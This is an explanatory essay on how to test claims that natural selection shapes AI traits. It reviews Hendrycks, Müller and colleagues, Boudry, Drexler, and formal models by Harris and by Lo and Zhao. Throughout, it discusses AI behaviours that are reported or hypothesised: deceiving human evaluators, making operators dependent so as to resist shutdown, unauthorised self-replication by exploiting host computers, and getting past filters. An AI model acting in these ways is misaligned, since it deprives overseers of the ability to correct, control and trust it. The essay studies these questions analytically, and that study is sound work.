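# How to test whether natural selection is changing AI traits

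## What selection arguments about AI claim

A trait spreads by natural selection when its carriers leave more descendants than others do and the descendants inherit it. Charles Darwin proposed this process to explain living things, but it doesn't require genes or cells, and some AI researchers and evolutionary biologists now apply it to AI. Companies, governments and hobbyists copy, modify and retire AI systems, and some systems leave many more successors than others. People who make selection arguments claim that selection among these systems will make certain traits common whatever developers intend, and that some of those traits, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, will harm people.

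A trait can also become common because developers build it in on purpose, customers ask for it, or training produces it as a side effect. A selection argument adds something only if it predicts observations that these more familiar explanations do not, and checking this requires a fairly exact statement of the argument.

### Lewontin's conditions

The usual starting point is a short list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness passes from parents to offspring. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the last principle asks for too much. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if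 tall individuals then lose their advantage. Lewontin's own later wording requires only that the trait be heritable. In terms that fit AI, the conditions are:

- Variation: members of the population differ in the trait.
- Heredity: copies and derivatives resemble their source more than they resemble other members of the population.
- Differential copying (biologists say "differential fitness"): variants leave different numbers of copies or derivatives.

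A hypothetical online library holds 100 prompts, the standing instructions that tell a language model how to behave, all written for email assistants. Users download a prompt, edit it and upload the result as a new entry. The library has variation because 20 of the prompts contain a line that makes the assistant end each reply by offering to do another task. It has heredity because users usually keep the line when they edit a prompt that has it and rarely add it to one that doesn't. It has differential copying because, in a month, users upload an average of three edited copies of each prompt with the line and two of each prompt without it. If every copy keeps what its source had, the month's new entries include 60 prompts with the line and 160 without, so the line appears in 27% of the new entries, up from 20% of the original prompts.

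In the example, the offer of another task is the *trait*, a feature that differs between systems and that an observer can record. A *lineage* is a chain of prompts, models, or personas (the characters that models play) in which each descends from an earlier one. A variant's *fitness* is the expected number of copies or derivatives it leaves in the next period, here three or two. *Selection* has occurred when a trait has become more common because people or machines copied or kept the variants that had it more often than others, and the copies inherited it.

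These conditions are easy to meet. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission qualifies. He did not require scarcity either, so two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. He also left open why one kind reproduces more than another. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random and that biological theory does not need a distinction between natural and artificial selection. A purchasing manager who picks one chatbot over another can therefore be an agent of selection, and a deliberate improvement can count as variation. AI development almost certainly meets the conditions, as does the history of web browsers, but we can infer very little from this about which traits will spread.

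A trait can vary, be strongly heritable and go with having more offspring without the population changing. Godfrey-Smith describes such a case, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the population stays the same because offspring tend to have a lower value of the trait than their parents. The same thing could happen in the prompt library. If 16 of the 60 users who copy a prompt with the line delete the line, 44 of the 220 new entries have it, so its frequency stays at 20% despite selection in its favor. Editing can also have the opposite effect. If users tended to add the line, it would spread even if prompts with it were not copied more often.

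### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the best-known selection argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued from two premises that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks's opening premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. He supports this partly by arguing that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Different users want different systems, so there will be many variants. Heredity can work through direct copying, modification of an earlier version, or imitation, and even developers who train a model from scratch reuse architectures and datasets that did well before. Some systems will spread further than others. These conditions show only that some selection will occur. To argue that it may be dominant, Hendrycks relies on competition. He expects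 firms and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI to beat those that hold back, so that competitive success determines which AIs spread more than any designer's wishes do. He also expects human choices to matter less and generations to get shorter as AIs take over the design of later AIs.

The other premise is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks defines selfishness by what a system does and not by what it intends: selfish behaviour increases the propagation of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant up a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it, is selfish in this sense without intending anything. For AI he gives several routes from selfishness to success:

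- An agent with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction never to break it, and will sometimes do better.
- An AI that a company has woven into its daily operations is harder to switch off than one that stands apart, so it is likelier to survive.
- An AI that merely appears useful can win adoption just as a useful one does.

Selection can produce cooperation through several known mechanisms, but Hendrycks argues that they will not protect people. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks (2024) reasons that an AI has no reason to reciprocate with humans once they have nothing to offer it, and that kin selection does not favor helping humans because AIs and humans have so little information in common.

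Hendrycks argues that if both premises hold, influential AIs will tend to have selfish traits even when some developers build well-behaved ones, because less constrained rivals will outcompete the well-behaved AIs. In the slides he says the strength of this tendency depends on how much competition and variation there is, and in the paper he allows that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could stop it.

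The premises need different kinds of evidence. Testing whether selection dominates requires measuring how much of the change in AI traits comes from differential copying and how much from redesign. Whether selection favours selfishness depends on the environment. If buyers abandon assistants that lie to them, for example, honesty spreads. The word "selfish" is also used very broadly. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, extends the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. If the term covers this much, nearly every commercially successful system has some selfish trait, and the conclusion is almost true by definition.

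### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, though this matters a good deal for what selection will produce. *Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, builds an argument around this point. It concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In a *breeder scenario*, humans set the criteria and decide which AI systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In an *ecosystem scenario*, an open environment that no one directs determines which systems leave copies.

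The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts their examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He disagrees with their view that methods like the Darwin Gödel Machine are edging towards the ecosystem scenario. Tierra, an artificial-life program, is a sealed digital environment where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one assigns them scores, and parasites appear among them, then parasites on those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming benchmarks. People chose the benchmarks, which makes it a case of breeding.

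Müller and colleagues expect ecosystem scenarios to reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They do not consider breeding safe either. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper by their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have bred animals for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. Müller and colleagues also warn that any imperfect attempt to stop systems from reproducing will favour the ones best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

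Müller and colleagues say that evolvable AI "may soon emerge" from current trends. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) later noted that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They added that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though it could lead to the ecosystem scenario, and that anyone speculating about the timescale should do so with restrained confidence. Their claim is thus mainly about a future transition, whereas Hendrycks treats market competition as selection that has already been shaping AI for decades. Finding no undirected selection in today's AI would count against a strong reading of Hendrycks, but not against the warning from Müller and colleagues.

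### What a testable claim has to fix in advance

Selection arguments about AI often reduce to the claim that the AIs that spread are those that are good at spreading. Biologists have long faced the same problem. *Fitness as a Function* (1986) recounts that critics have repeatedly charged that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology and explains nothing. If "fittest" just means "left the most descendants", then the fittest leave the most descendants whatever happens. *Tautology 3*, an essay on the philosophy of biology, describes a common fix, which is to define fitness as expected rather than actual reproduction. A fitter variant can then still do badly through bad luck, and a claim about its fitness can turn out to be wrong.

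That repair removes the circularity, but it does not yet produce a prediction about AI. To make one, a researcher has to specify the trait, the population and the measure of fitness before looking at the outcome.

A test starts by naming a trait because Godfrey-Smith applies the conditions for natural selection to one trait at a time. If a population shows variation, heredity and fitness differences only in general, it follows at most that some trait will change. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. Someone who picked the trait after seeing the results could therefore cite the success of either an honest or a dishonest assistant as evidence of selection. A prediction made in advance, such as "Assistants will agree with users' false statements more often next year than this year", can be shown to be wrong.

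The choice of population matters because a trait can spread in one population while declining in another. Lewontin gives the example of a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell multiply at the expense of normal ones, but a mould with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the abnormal ones, even though selection among moulds works against them. In AI, a trait might help a prompt spread among the users of one app while driving customers away from the app. Copies of a prompt, versions of a commercial model, and derivatives of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and redistribute) are separate populations, so a trend in one is not evidence about the others.

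The choice of fitness measure can also reverse a conclusion about selection. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into exactly two offspring, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. The types have equal numbers of offspring per individual, but A grows much faster over time. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that reproductive output is only one proxy for fitness, so survival is another option. For an AI model, possible measures include downloads, derivatives, hours of use and months in service. A popular model that no one builds on scores high on hours of use and zero on derivatives.

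A measure of a trait's advantage must also state the environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which a mutant RNA molecule and the original type both doubled every minute in ordinary conditions. When the experimenters added a chemical that inhibits copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. No single number describes the mutant's advantage in both conditions, or will describe a flattering chatbot's advantage across consumer apps, hospitals and law firms.

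Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a similar point to regulators. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to apply without measurable thresholds. They ask developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, model merges and other parts that one version can pass to the next. These records would also supply much of the data needed to test for selection.

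### Three signatures to look for

Selection arguments differ from ordinary accounts of product development on the role of intent. If competition shapes AI traits regardless of what developers want, its effects should be detectable in the data. Three possible effects follow fairly directly from the arguments above.

One possible sign of selection is a trait that spreads against the developer's intent. For example, a developer might publish a rule that its models must not flatter users and train against flattery, yet the flattering variants might still leave more derivatives each quarter until flattery is common. Testing for this requires evidence of what the developer wanted at the time, such as a published specification or a training target, because intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact.

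Another claim is that a trait can harm users and persist because it helps the systems that have it propagate. Hendrycks's example is an AI that makes its operators depend on it, so that it becomes hard to switch off. Evidence for this claim has to show that systems with the trait last longer or leave more copies than similar systems without it, and that the trait is the reason. Showing that a harmful trait persists is not enough, since a fault can survive for years because no one knows how to remove it.

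The last is a shift in frequency with no matching deliberate change. In the prompt library, the share of prompts with the extra line rose from 20% to 27% although no user added the line to a prompt that lacked it. Detecting this among real AI systems requires records of what developers and users changed, when they changed it, and which variants they copied. With only a few variants in the population, chance differences in copying can produce a rise of the same size.

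## Listing the rival explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a survey finds that AI assistants agree with users' false statements more often this year than last. Several causes could produce this increase, so a researcher who suspects selection has to list the alternatives and work out where their predictions differ.

### Five explanations for one increase

Under the *design explanation*, a trait became more common because developers put it there on purpose. A company might decide that correcting users is rude and instruct its assistant to avoid it. The increase should then follow the decision and appear in that company's products first. The decision should also leave traces in instructions, training targets or release notes.

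The *demand explanation* is that buyers or users wanted the trait and developers supplied it. For example, a company may have no view about manners but notice that customers rate agreeable answers higher. Demand can also remove a trait. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry argues that if customers want safe and accurate AI, companies have an incentive to supply it, and that companies hurry to correct chatbots that encourage suicide.

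Under the *learning explanation*, an individual system acquired the trait through training or through imitation during use. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) explain deception, threats and blackmail by language models this way. They argue that the models have absorbed the statistical record of human dealings, including negotiations and conflicts, and that it is a conceptual error to see malign agency in the results. Boudry likewise expects a model to write like a rogue AI when someone puts it in a story about one, just as it would declare its love in a romance. A trait that arises this way can appear in the first model of its kind, even though that model has no ancestors or competitors.

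In the *selection explanation*, people copy and keep agreeable assistants more often than others, so agreeableness can become more common even if no individual assistant changes after its release. In *drift*, some variants also leave more copies than others, but for reasons unrelated to the trait. For example, if a company releases the most agreeable of ten models in a week when its main rival is offline, that model may gain many derivatives through luck.

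These processes can work together. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolvable AI, unlike living organisms, will be able to inherit acquired traits. A chatbot could therefore learn to flatter during training, and selection could then spread the flattering version. It is therefore useful to ask which process produced most of the increase.

### What each explanation predicts

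The table covers the three signatures of selection described above and three more observations. "Yes" means an explanation makes the observation fairly likely. Biased editing, such as the users' habit of deleting a line in the prompt library, counts here as learning because it too changes a trait without any difference in how often people copy the variants.

| Observation | Design | Demand | Learning | Selection | Drift |
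|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trait spreads although developers try to remove it | No | Only if users want it | Yes, if training rewards it by accident | Yes, if its carriers leave more copies | Rarely, and mostly in small populations |
| A trait that harms users persists | Only if it benefits the developer | Only if users want it anyway or cannot see the harm | Yes, until someone works out how to train it away | Yes, if it helps its carriers last longer or leave more copies | For a time, if it has no effect on copying |
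| A trait becomes more common without a deliberate change | No | Yes, if users switch to products that already have it | Yes, if systems change during training or use | Yes, if its carriers leave more copies | Yes, but a decrease is just as likely |
| A trait that nobody rewarded changes as a side effect | Sometimes, as an engineering accident | Only if it comes with something users want | Yes, if training ties it to a rewarded trait | Yes, if it is correlated with a trait under selection | Yes, but with no link to the reward |
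| A trait returns after developers remove it | Only if they decide to restore it | Yes, if customers ask for it back | Yes, in newly trained systems, even if no carriers survive | Yes, spreading from surviving carriers or new variants | Rarely more than once |
| Some lineages replace others, with little change inside each | Only if developers replace whole product lines | Yes, if users switch products | No | Yes, and the winners have the trait | Yes, but the winners need not have the trait |

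No row has a "yes" only under selection. For example, selection and training can both produce side effects. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), accuracy collapsed when the market charged AI agents for the length of their output but not for wrong answers, although no agent knew the rules. For side effects of training, the paper cites an experiment by other researchers in which models trained to write insecure code misbehaved in unrelated areas. To tell selection from training, a researcher has to find out whether individual systems changed or some systems displaced others.

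Suppose two families of assistants are equally common. One agrees with 30% of false statements and the other with 60%, so the average is 45%. A year later the more agreeable family makes up 80% of assistants, and the average has risen to 54% although no assistant has changed. The average would also have reached 54% if the families had stayed equally common and each had become nine points more agreeable. Selection could explain the shift in the families' shares but not the change within each family. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, separates the two effects when both occur at once.

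Where a trait starts to reappear can also help distinguish the explanations. Suppose a developer removes flattery from every model and deletes the old versions. A learning explanation still predicts flattery in the next model trained on the same data. A selection explanation predicts that flattery will spread from copies someone kept, or from a new variant, at a speed that depends on how many more copies the flattering variants leave. If demand brings it back, there should be customer complaints followed by a decision to restore it.

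Users have passed on some chatbot characters, such as the mystical "spiral personas", by posting prompts that recreate them. A harmful character of this kind might persist because of these posts, or because the underlying model has learned to produce it whenever a conversation takes a certain turn. If the model has learned it, the character should also appear among users who have never seen the posts.

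### Weighing an observation with a likelihood ratio

A *distinctive prediction* is an observation that is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if selection is the main cause, divided by its probability if a rival is the main cause. A researcher who has odds in mind before seeing the evidence multiplies them by this ratio:

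odds after = odds before × P(observation if selection) / P(observation if rival)

In an invented case, flattering assistants become more common even though their developers train against flattery. Before seeing this, a researcher gives selection a 20% chance of being the main cause of any increase, which is odds of 1 to 4. The researcher judges that the observation had a 60% chance of occurring under selection and a 20% chance under each rival explanation, so it was three times as likely under selection. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

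Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 traits like this one, selection is the main cause of 20, and 12 of those show the observation. Something else is the main cause of the other 80, and 16 of those show it. Selection is therefore the main cause of 12 of the 28 traits that show the observation. The observation raises the probability of selection from 20% to 43%, which is still less than half.

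Suppose that users enjoy flattery and move to assistants that offer it. The observation would then be 60% likely under demand, just as it is under selection, so the likelihood ratio between the two would fall to 1. If demand were the only rival explanation, the probability of selection would stay at 20%, however striking the observation looked.

With more rivals, the result lies in between. Suppose demand is the main cause of 40 of the 100 traits, and design, learning or drift is the main cause of another 40. The observation now appears in 12 of the 20 selection cases, 24 of the 40 demand cases and 8 of the 40 others, so the probability of selection rises from 20% to 27%. Only design, learning and drift become less probable, and demand remains twice as probable as selection.

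To tell demand from selection, a researcher needs a case where the two predict different results. The researcher could give users a flattering version and a plain version of the same assistant, describe the difference, and ask which they want to keep. If most keep the flattering version, demand explains its success. If most choose the plain one and flattering assistants still spread elsewhere, demand for flattery is a poor explanation.

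A researcher can multiply the likelihood ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent given each explanation. Two such observations with a ratio of 3 each would raise the researcher's probability for the favored explanation from 20% to 69%. But if one observation is a rise in downloads and the other is a rise in derivatives that followed from those downloads, multiplying their ratios counts much the same evidence twice.

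### Where demand ends and selection begins

A dispute that began with a reply to Hendrycks centers on whether demand and selection predict different things. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, argues that AI is domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. The paper takes its criterion from biology, where a population is domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion because most choose their own mates. Domesticated AI systems can still be unsafe, since an army could select them for lethality.

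Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they dispute that selfishness follows. In their reading, Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding but draws a conclusion that holds only when no one directs the selection. Breeders have often produced the opposite of selfishness. People kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, so many breeds have become meek.

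Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition does not change this as long as customers, regulators and courts punish harm. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aviation because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well.

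Boudry and Friederich also think the word "selfish" explains nothing where humans choose. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like them. Saying that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by growing floppy ears is not strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to that explanation. In the terms of the example above, the likelihood ratio is 1. They think talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no one with intentions does the selecting.

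Müller and colleagues reply that this picture assumes central control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say that anyone can cheaply copy and modify open-weight models, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which variants succeed. They say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They add that selection happens in stages. A firm may select for docility, but the platforms that later use its model may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

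Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crop varieties, for example, came from countless decisions by farmers who had no common plan. Since people want different things from AI, he expects their choices to push it in many directions rather than towards a single selfish type. If a platform selects for engagement, he attributes the harm to its owners' pursuit of profit, as with companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive.

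He is right that having many selectors does not by itself make selection undirected. But he also says that the farmers' decisions were often unconscious, which weakens his reply. Darwin treated unconscious selection as intermediate between deliberate breeding and natural selection, as Boudry and Friederich themselves explain. A farmer who sows seed from whichever plants survived the winter is not deliberately choosing any of their other traits.

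Whether demand explains a trait's spread depends less on how many people choose a system than on whether they choose it for that trait. If users pick an assistant because it flatters them, demand is enough to explain the flattery. If they pick it because it is cheap, and cheap assistants happen to flatter, demand for low prices explains the copying, but nobody wanted the flattery. To predict that flattery will spread, a researcher would also need to know that the two traits occur together and that copies inherit both. Demand explains even less if an assistant spreads without anyone choosing it, for example by writing its own instructions into files that other assistants read.

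### Traits that breeders cannot see

The debate continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In a short commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied that even breeding can go wrong because evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic". Testers observe what a complex system does, not why, so they can easily miss a catastrophic failure that occurs very rarely. Müller and colleagues also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it.

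In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that testers will probably see only outward behavior and that this carries some risk, but he points out that the same was true of dog breeders, who knew nothing of genetics for thousands of years. But in their joint paper, he and Friederich note that breeding sometimes made potatoes and other crops poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. Breeders can therefore fully control reproduction and still get a harmful trait that they didn't choose and couldn't see. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, suggests that the risk would be lower if an AI's reproduction depended on objective criteria instead of human judgment.

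Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend, as a sign that domestication works. Scores are also likely to rise if developers keep the models that behave well in tests and cannot see how they behave elsewhere, so rising scores do little to distinguish the two explanations. Records of how models behave in ordinary use, or in tests that developers didn't use to decide which models to keep, would distinguish them better.

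Boudry also doubts that selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. He notes that developers have improved chess programs for decades, and that the programs now far outplay grandmasters but are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents that run code and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Much of this exchange is about selfishness, which may be the wrong focus. In 2026, the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao published "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous" in *Philosophy of Science*. Pilgrim and colleagues list it among the works that warn of uncontrolled AI evolution. If the title is right, Boudry and Friederich could win the argument about selfishness without showing that evolving AI is safe. For example, the agents in the simulated market gave useless answers because short answers were cheap, and none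 pursued an interest of its own. A test can therefore measure the rate of wrong answers without settling whether the behavior is selfish.

### What selection acts on in machine learning

Another objection, from Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), is that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". The training algorithm adjusts parameters, the numbers inside a model, to reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep the architectures and procedures that produce useful models. A system gains nothing at any of these levels by prolonging its own existence.

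Drexler points to two further differences from biology. An organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, whereas a training algorithm can use a poor set of parameters to work out how to adjust them. Developers also copy good ideas between unrelated AI systems through publications and shared code, while bats cannot acquire the wings of birds. This second difference makes selection harder to detect, because two models may share a trait without either descending from the other.

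He compares AI development to animal breeding, with developers selecting systems for being useful and pleasing to people. The danger he expects is that systems will become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media algorithms did when companies optimized them for engagement. He attributes self-preserving behavior in language models largely to learned imitation of the people who wrote the training data. In a note, however, he lists economic pressure on AI and corporate entities as another possible source.

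Boudry's argument is strongest for what happens during training. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, other people decide whether to copy it whole, and some models have far more derivatives than others. Boudry quotes Drexler to support the broader claim that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. That claim is empirical and could be false for some populations. If deceptive models stayed in service longer than similar honest ones, or had more derivatives, because users mistook them for better models, then deception would affect propagation even if no model had any interest in spreading.

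The population to examine may also include more than the models themselves. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both the model and the agentic system around it, meaning the software that lets it take actions. A trait could spread through prompts or stored memories while the model's parameters stay the same, and Drexler's account of training would not rule this out.

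### What would count against each side

According to Boudry, a Darwinian account of AI deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Deceptiveness would also have to be heritable and increase fitness in the environment where selection takes place. Boudry and Friederich add that each generation would have to be slightly more selfish and dominant than the last, without developers selecting effectively against these traits. A single model that deceives its testers would not meet this standard.

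The condition about developers needs a time limit. Deception might spread for several years before a developer reversed it, and someone could then say that the response had been effective all along. A researcher can avoid this by deciding in advance how many generations a rise would have to span to count.

AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would also end domestication as Boudry and Friederich define it. The self-replication that Müller and colleagues cite shows that some systems can do this. To show that such systems are evolving, a researcher would also need to find that the copies meet Lewontin's conditions.

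Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, name no observation that would count against their view. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle neglects the benefits lost by restricting a technology. Both points are about what governments should do under uncertainty, and neither helps show whether selection is changing AI.

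Their arguments have testable consequences. If selecting for capability erodes control, more capable generations should be harder to correct or shut down, at least in situations that developers did not use to choose between models. It would count against Müller and colleagues if capability rose for many generations while failures to accept correction or shutdown, including rare ones, became less frequent. If decentralized selection works like an ecosystem, open-weight models in communities with very different tastes should come to share traits that help them spread, such as the ability to get past filters. If the models in each community mainly come to match what its members say they want, Boudry's comparison with many independent breeders fits better.

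The strongest evidence against Drexler would be that self-preserving behavior became more common because the systems that showed it stayed in service longer. The researcher would have to rule out imitation, for example by comparing models trained on the same data. If developers removed stories about self-preservation from the data and the behavior disappeared, that would support Drexler. If the behavior then became common again among the models that people kept longest, imitation of those stories could not explain its return.

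## Deriving predictions from mathematical models of AI evolution

Hendrycks and his critics argue almost entirely in words, which makes it hard to say how fast a trait should spread or under what conditions. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a version of this problem in a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one. Hendrycks cites two mathematical results, the Price equation and Fisher's theorem, but describes them only in words.

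Cowen named two things a model should include. First, people copy and recommend AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least for a while. Second, people can use contracts to reward an AI for good work, as they do with employees, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

Harris (2026) models AIs that design their own successors. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model when selection would favor AIs that benefit people. In both models, humans influence which AIs get copied, as Cowen wanted. Neither model fully covers Cowen's point about contracts, because the AIs inherit their behavior and do not adjust their effort to what they are offered.

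### Programs that design their successors

Harris starts from a standard biological model in which types reproduce at different rates and random mutation changes some of their offspring. Without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average (Fisher's fundamental theorem). It can never fall, because variance is never negative. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5.

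For AI, Harris replaces random mutation with design. His model has one equation:

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t)

- y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t.
- Q_nm is the probability that program m, when it designs a successor, designs program n. Humans do not control it.
- f_m is the fitness of program m, meaning the computing power that humans give to its descendants. They can base it on scores in a task or on their own judgment.
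- Σ_m means adding up the contributions of all parent programs m.

The possible designs form a tree that keeps branching, so no program ever recurs, and a successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris calls a trait heritable only if every successor its carriers could design also has it. This is much stricter than Lewontin's condition, which requires only some resemblance between parent and offspring. Descent from a particular program is always heritable in this sense, but a habit such as flattery might not be.

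Fisher's theorem fails in this model. Harris's simplest counterexample is a single line of programs in which each designs a less fit successor, so average fitness falls towards zero. Hendrycks cites the theorem to argue that populations with more variation adapt faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for AIs that redesign each other. The Price equation still holds because it is an algebraic identity that accounts for differences between parents and offspring.

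A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows fourfold every two generations, an average factor of 2 per generation. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 grows 4.84-fold in the same time and eventually displaces it, even though the alternating lineage has the higher arithmetic mean fitness, 2.5. Counting a model's immediate derivatives can therefore mislead researchers about which lineage will win.

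Harris needs two more assumptions to show that fitness rises to its maximum. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, "η-locking", is that every program has at least a fixed probability η (eta), greater than zero, of designing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies. Developers do something similar when they keep an old model in service alongside its replacement, although a real model's fitness can change as users' tastes change. Under both assumptions, almost all programs end up close to the highest fitness that the tree allows, but one rare program might still cause a catastrophe.

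### Where deception gets its advantage

Harris then models fitness as the sum of a contribution from capability and a contribution from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same assumptions, both rise to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 1, the population approaches a total of 11. Deception becomes as common and effective as it can, even though it supplies only a small part of the total.

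Harris assumes in his model, without explanation, that deception is rewarded. He proves that a small reward is enough for selection to favor deception, provided deception does not reduce capability and the two evolve independently. If every deceptive strategy reduced capability by 2 units, honest programs could reach a fitness of 10 and deceptive ones only 9, so selection would favor honesty.

Harris also keeps the reward for deception fixed, whereas real evaluators can improve. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports simulations of populations in which most alignment strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well. Only better evaluators combined with tests that adapted to the models improved results on fitness, deception and true values together. This suggests that the advantage of deception depends on how people test models.

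### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao count AI instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a policy, such as those in one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they say takes three months to a year. The inherited trait is the lineage's *aligned share*, the fraction of instances that provide a service to people. The other instances are "self-directed" and spend everything they earn on making more copies.

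Alignment reduces an AI's immediate reproduction because serving people uses resources that could have gone into making copies. If the service makes people richer and they spend the money on all AIs alike, the lineage that provided it gains no advantage over its rivals. Selection can favor alignment only if people treat aligned instances better than others.

Lo and Zhao's main idea is that this could happen after a shared failure. Instances with the same parameters or infrastructure can all fail at once, and people may then choose which ones to restore. Alignment works like insurance because it brings a small loss in normal times but a better chance of being restored after a failure.

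For example, a shock might hit one generation in 20. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.8. In a shock, people restore every aligned instance but no self-directed ones, so each aligned instance leaves 1 copy and each self-directed one leaves none.

| Aligned share | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor in a shock | Descendants per starting instance after 19 normal generations and one shock |
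|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.5 | About 98,900 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.0 | About 70,800 |

The self-directed lineage grows fastest until the shock wipes it out. The fully aligned lineage survives but pays for more insurance than it needs. A 50% share does better than any other. Lo and Zhao's general formula, for people who restore AIs but give no other rewards, is:

best aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

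- p is the probability of a shock in any generation, here 0.05.
- c is the cost of alignment, the fraction of its normal copies that an aligned instance gives up, here 0.10.
- s is the *targeting accuracy*. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. In the example, s is 1.
- h is the lineage's capacity to restore its own instances, divided by people's capacity to restore them. In the example, h is 0.

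The formula applies when s is above one half. A negative result means that selection favors zero alignment, and a result above 1 means that it favors full alignment. In the example, only the first term remains, so the result is 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

### The targeting threshold

At a targeting accuracy of one half, people help both kinds of instance equally often, so selection doesn't favor any alignment, however much the AIs depend on people. Slightly better targeting isn't enough, because self-directed instances still get much of the help without the disadvantage of being aligned. With the shock rate and cost from the example, the best share of aligned instances is 38% at an accuracy of 90%, 2.5% at 75%, and zero below about 74%. If shocks came once in 50 generations, that threshold would rise to about 86%.

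Self-repair weakens the incentive further. In the example, selection favors no alignment once a lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches about 53% of people's capacity to restore it, even if people never make a mistake.

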